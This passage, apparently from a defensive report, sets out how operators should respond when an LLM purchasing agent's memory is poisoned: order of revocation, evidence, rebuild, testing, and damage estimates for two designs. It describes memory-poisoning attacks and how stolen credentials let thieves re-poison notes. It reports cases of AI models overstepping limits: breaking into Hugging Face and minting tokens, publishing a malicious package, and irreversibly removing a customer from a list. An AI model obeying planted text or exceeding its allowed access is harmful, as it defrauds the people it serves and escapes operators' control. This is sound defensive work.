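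Zhu and Wang prove that these limits hold if every protected action goes through the broker and the ledger's records are complete and authentic. Their prototype handled all 32 test cases as intended, allowing 14 and refusing 18. A simplified rule that checked each new version separately got 29 right, and one of its errors let two copies use the same allowance. The researchers wrote the cases themselves, and the prototype doesn't verify who is sending a request, which a real deployment would have to do.

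### What the operator should not rewind

An operator who rewinds an agent's memory must therefore leave its permissions and its records of completed actions as they are. After restoring the purchasing assistant's day-60 memory on day 75, the operator would need to take each kind of information from a different place:

| Information | Where it should come from |
|---|---|
| Notes and summaries | The day-60 copy, plus any later notes the operator can safely rebuild |
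| Payments made and messages sent | The payment company's and email provider's current records |
| Used approvals and money spent | The current external ledger |
| Permissions | The current external list, after a review of recent additions |

The last row needs a review because the poisoned memory may have led someone to grant a permission, as when the buyer approved supplier A's supposed new account on day 63. If that approval went into the external list, keeping the list unchanged would leave part of the attack in place.

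One cautious approach is to give the restored assistant only the permissions in both the day-60 list and the current one. It couldn't order from supplier F, because the buyer had removed that permission by day 75, and it couldn't pay the false account, because nobody had approved that account by day 60. It would also lose any legitimate permissions added in the two weeks in between, which the buyer would have to grant again.

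## In what order should an operator respond, and how much damage remains?

A careful restore can still fail if the operator does it too early. If a thief has a working copy of the purchasing assistant's storage credential, they can change the restored notes as soon as the operator puts them back. The operator therefore has to take the steps in a particular order:

1. Stop the agent and its scheduled jobs.
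2. Revoke its authority at each issuer, including any tokens it obtained or passed on.
3. Copy the evidence to a place the agent can't reach.
4. Find the first bad input.
5. Rebuild the memory from a recovery point and trusted instructions.
6. Test the rebuilt agent without real credentials.
7. Issue new credentials.

### Why this order

The operator should first pause the agent, because it can do harm and write more notes in every further turn. Closing the conversation isn't enough, because a timer may start a new session. The operator should not wipe the agent, so that its files stay intact for investigators.

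*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which deals with hidden instructions that could spread between agents, includes revoking the agent's access in its first step, along with turning off automatic forwarding and synchronisation and making shared storage read-only. If the operator can reach the agent's machine, stopping the agent first delays revocation by only a few minutes. If they can't be sure the agent has stopped, they should revoke its access immediately.

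An operator has to revoke a leaked key at the issuer, because deleting it from the agent's machine leaves every copy working. The operator also has to revoke any tokens the agent created. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the models created new tokens with permission to change code. If Hugging Face had revoked only the credentials the models used at first, the new tokens might have kept working.

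To find such tokens, the operator needs a record of who granted what to whom. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends recording these grants and giving each one an expiry time. It also warns that software which checks permissions only at start-up may keep acting on an old "allow" decision. The operator may therefore have to restart connected services before a revocation takes effect.

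The operator should copy the evidence before the repair overwrites it. This includes the agent's memory, summaries, schedules, instruction files and installed skills, along with the records of outside services. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends saving the model's original outputs too, since investigators may not be able to reproduce them. The logs are more trustworthy if the agent could never write to them, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends denying it that access.

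The operator looks for the first bad input before rebuilding the memory, because the date of that input determines which recovery points are clean. Finding it also shows how the text got in. If the assistant still saves whatever suppliers send it, another document could poison the new memory within a day. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) advises organisations to check backups for signs of compromise before using them, and to fix the root cause before putting a restored system back into use.

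During the rebuild, the operator should restore the standing instructions from their own copy, since the agent may have edited the one it was using. Other agents must not send their old notes back to the restored agent. The operator should also take permissions and the list of completed payments from current outside records, not from the recovery point.

### Testing before the new credentials

The operator can test the rebuilt assistant with a simulated payment service and mailbox. The test tasks have to make the assistant retrieve the relevant memories, because in the review by Truong-Le and colleagues, 31 of 34 attacks on memory and retrieval took effect when the agent retrieved or recalled the planted text. So for the purchasing assistant, a test about supplier A's next invoice is more useful than one about holiday dates.

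Passing a few tests is weak evidence that the assistant has stopped obeying the planted text. If it still obeys the text in 10% of relevant tasks, it has a 12% chance of passing 20 independent tests (0.9^20). The operator should also keep testing after a restart and a compaction, in case either brings old text back.

The operator can check the tests by running them on the preserved poisoned copy, on an isolated machine. If that copy also passes, the tests can't detect this attack. Some tests should check that the agent still has useful knowledge, such as the delivery terms agreed with supplier B, because a repair can remove good memories along with the bad.

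The operator issues new credentials last, starting with those that grant the least access. For example, the assistant could read invoices for a few days before it can pay them again.

### Two ways to get the order wrong

Suppose the operator replaces the payment key on the morning of day 75, restarts the assistant and plans to clean its memory over the next two days. Over those two days, the assistant handles 2 × 40 = 80 turns with poisoned notes and a valid new key. If the assistant holds the key itself, the planted text may make it send the key to the attacker, and the operator would have to replace it again. If a credential broker holds the key instead, the hijacked assistant could still use it.

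Incident guides often use "rotate" to mean both cancelling an old key and issuing a new one. After a theft from an otherwise healthy system, an operator can do both at once. With a poisoned agent, the operator should cancel the old key at step 2 and wait until step 7 to issue another. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations that suspect a compromised plugin to disable it and rotate the keys it could reach before investigating further. That works if the new keys go only to healthy software.

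The opposite mistake is to restore the memory while old permissions still work. Suppose the company keeps the memory files in its cloud storage and the thief has copied the assistant's storage credential. The operator restores the day-60 notes and the assistant passes its tests. An hour later, the thief writes the false bank account back into the notes, perhaps in different words. The operator may not look for this second compromise because the incident seems to be over.

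### How current guidance compares

NIST's recommendations for response and recovery cover computer incidents of every kind and don't deal specifically with an agent's memory. Its advice on backups still applies, but a malware scan wouldn't recognise a false bank account as a sign of compromise. NIST also discusses letting an intruder continue in an isolated environment so that responders can gather evidence, and warns that delaying containment can be dangerous.

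For a model with memory, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends three short-term measures: resetting the memory, isolating the session and purging the conversation history. It tells responders to make forensic copies before containment. Copying first gives a running agent more time to act, which is another reason to pause it before making the copies.

The coalition also provides a step-by-step playbook for a memory attack called MINJA. Responders suspend access to the suspect memory, alert the security team, analyse the text, and then delete or relabel the bad records or reset the agent. The playbook has no step for revoking credentials or listing other memories written from the bad ones. The wider framework does include revoking leaked keys, so a responder who followed only the playbook could miss that step.

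The volunteer-led OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) organises its incident guide around NIST's phases. The guide has sections on attacks against AI systems, supply chains and outside model providers, but no separate section for memory. OWASP does recognise the threat, and Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* lists memory and context poisoning as the sixth risk, but a list of risks doesn't set out what an operator should do first.

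The Frontier Model Forum warns of memory poisoning and recommends audit logs to support investigations, but doesn't say in what order to respond or how to repair memory. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency asks government agencies to define how they will audit and purge agents' memory. This is useful preparation, but a purge alone doesn't revoke a token or recover good notes.

Of these, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* comes closest to describing the full sequence. It recommends rebuilding memories from records that show where each one came from, instead of restoring the whole database unexamined. It also recommends that the operator replace credentials, check the broker's rules and test the agent before gradually restoring network and messaging access. The paper is an analysis and includes no experiment comparing this order with others.

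*AIR* (2026) proposes building detection, containment and recovery into the agent's own working loop. An agent built this way could respond faster than a person, but an operator who suspects a hijack also needs an external way to stop the agent, one that planted text can't influence.

### The purchasing assistant under two designs

The damage that remains after a correct response depends largely on choices the operator made before the attack. In the *shared design*, every session can search the whole memory and the assistant holds static keys. The operator has nightly backups but no separate log of what the assistant read.

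In the *partitioned design*, each session loads one supplier's notes, and a credential broker holds the keys. The operator keeps protected nightly snapshots, a record of each memory's sources, and a log of everything the assistant read in the last 14 days.

In both designs, the assistant reads supplier A's poisoned document at the end of day 60. The calculation also assumes that:

- in the shared design, a thief copies the static keys immediately, and the backups survive;
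- in the partitioned design, the planted text and everything based on it stay in supplier A's partition;
- each supplier takes up a twelfth of the assistant's time, and the assistant works around the clock;
- the assistant takes ten actions a day that it can't undo, such as payments and emails;
- the operator finds the source and revokes all access as soon as they discover the attack.

If the operator discovers the attack after D days, the damage in the shared design is

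readable turns = 40 × (60 + D)

hours of usable authority = 24 × D

turns lost from memory = 40 × D

irreversible actions exposed = 10 × D

An action counts as exposed if the attacker could have influenced it, whether or not they did. The partitioned design has a twelfth as many readable turns, hours and exposed actions. The model rewrites supplier A's notes from the log, so the assistant loses only what the log no longer covers.

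| Damage | Shared, 1 day | Shared, 14 days | Shared, 30 days | Partitioned, 1 day | Partitioned, 14 days | Partitioned, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable turns | 2,440 | 2,960 | 3,600 | 203 | 247 | 300 |
| Hours of usable authority | 24 | 336 | 720 | 2 | 28 | 60 |
| Turns lost from memory | 40 | 560 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 53 |
| Turns whose notes the model rewrites | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 47 | 47 |
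| Irreversible actions exposed | 10 | 140 | 300 | 1 | 12 | 25 |

The attacker can also do more during those hours in the shared design, because they can use the copied keys at any time from their own computer. In the partitioned design, the attacker has no copy of the keys and can act only through the assistant's sessions with supplier A, within the broker's limits.

The partitions do little against an attacker who only wants a false payment to supplier A, because the assistant loads the partition with the planted text when it pays supplier A. The control that matters against this attack is checking the account number against an independent source. If the assistant loads all twelve partitions for the yearly budget while supplier A's is poisoned, as many turns become readable as in the shared design.

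No repair reverses the actions in the bottom row. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a case from August in which an AI assistant booking gym classes for its user removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo it. The operator has to contact the bank about payments and the recipients about emails, and should do so as soon as the agent has stopped, without waiting for the memory repair.

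### Which losses grow with the delay

The delays of 1, 14 and 30 days are assumptions, but long delays are plausible because a planted note can sit unused for weeks. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a hypothetical example much like the purchasing assistant, in which an attacker uses a procurement agent's excessive privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the trusted agent carried out the actions, which delays detection.

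In the shared design, extending the detection delay from 1 day to 30 increases the number of turns the attacker can read by only 48%, because 2,400 of them existed before the attack. The other losses grow thirtyfold. Faster detection therefore greatly reduces unauthorised actions and lost work, but the operator has to limit the exposure of earlier turns in advance, by partitioning or erasing them.

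Erasure makes early detection more valuable. Suppose the operator of the shared design erases the text of each turn after 14 days. An attacker who reads everything available each day can collect

40 × (14 + D)

turns, or 600, 1,120 and 1,760 for the three delays, plus whatever the assistant's notes preserve from earlier.

Some losses appear suddenly when a retention period ends. The partitioned design loses no turns if the operator discovers the attack within 14 days. If discovery takes 30 days, the log no longer covers days 61 to 76, and the assistant loses the notes from supplier A's 53 turns in that period. If the operator also kept snapshots for only 14 days, no clean one would remain. Lin and colleagues point out that snapshots, logs of memory writes and audits of what a summary changed support different recovery tasks, so an operator should set a retention period for each.

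Some actions can cause harm before even a quick response stops them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes an Anthropic evaluation in which a model published a malicious software package on a public site. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. For actions like this, setting a limit or requiring approval beforehand is more useful than detecting the action quickly.

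### When nobody can find the first bad input

An operator who can't find the source should still complete the first three steps, because stopping the agent and revoking its access don't depend on knowing where the planted text is. The operator can then narrow down when the text was planted by testing old snapshots. Programmers use the same method, called bisection, to find the change that introduced a fault.

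Suppose the operator has a snapshot from every night up to day 74 and knows that the assistant started clean. They load the snapshot from day 37 on an isolated machine and give it the task that revealed the problem. If the assistant behaves normally, they next test a snapshot from the later half. If it doesn't, they test one from the earlier half. By continuing to halve the range, they need at most seven tests to find the two consecutive nights between which the behaviour changed, so a person has only one day's 40 turns to read.

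Each test needs several runs because a poisoned agent doesn't always follow the planted instruction. If it follows the instruction half the time, ten runs leave about a 0.1% chance (0.5^10) of mistaking a poisoned snapshot for a clean one. The tests identify the night when the agent's behaviour changed, which may be later than the night when the planted text arrived. For example, a test about invoices might not trigger an instruction that waits for the yearly budget. The operator should therefore include tasks such as the yearly budget in the tests or choose a recovery point some days earlier.

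If the tests give no clear answer, the operator can treat everything the assistant learned from outside text as suspect. The new memory would start from the company's supplier register, contracts, payment records and the buyer's instructions, once someone has checked these for recent changes that relied on the assistant. In the shared design, this could mean giving up the notes from all 2,960 turns, but with partitions and good evidence that the problem is confined to supplier A, it means giving up the notes from about 247. The old memory can stay in quarantine, where people can look up a fact and verify it before adding it to the new memory.

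NIST similarly advises that an organisation may have to replace its hardware after a highly sophisticated intrusion whose full extent remains unknown. Starting with an empty memory is usually cheaper than buying new hardware, but it doesn't help if the operator copies across an instruction file or skill that contains the planted text, so those need to come from a trusted source too.

When the assistant returns to work, the operator may still be unsure whether its memory is clean. They can let it prepare payments while the buyer approves each one, and widen its permissions as staff confirm more of its records. If the buyer can't review every payment for that long, a weekly spending limit at the payment company caps what can be lost each week, even if the memory is still corrupted.
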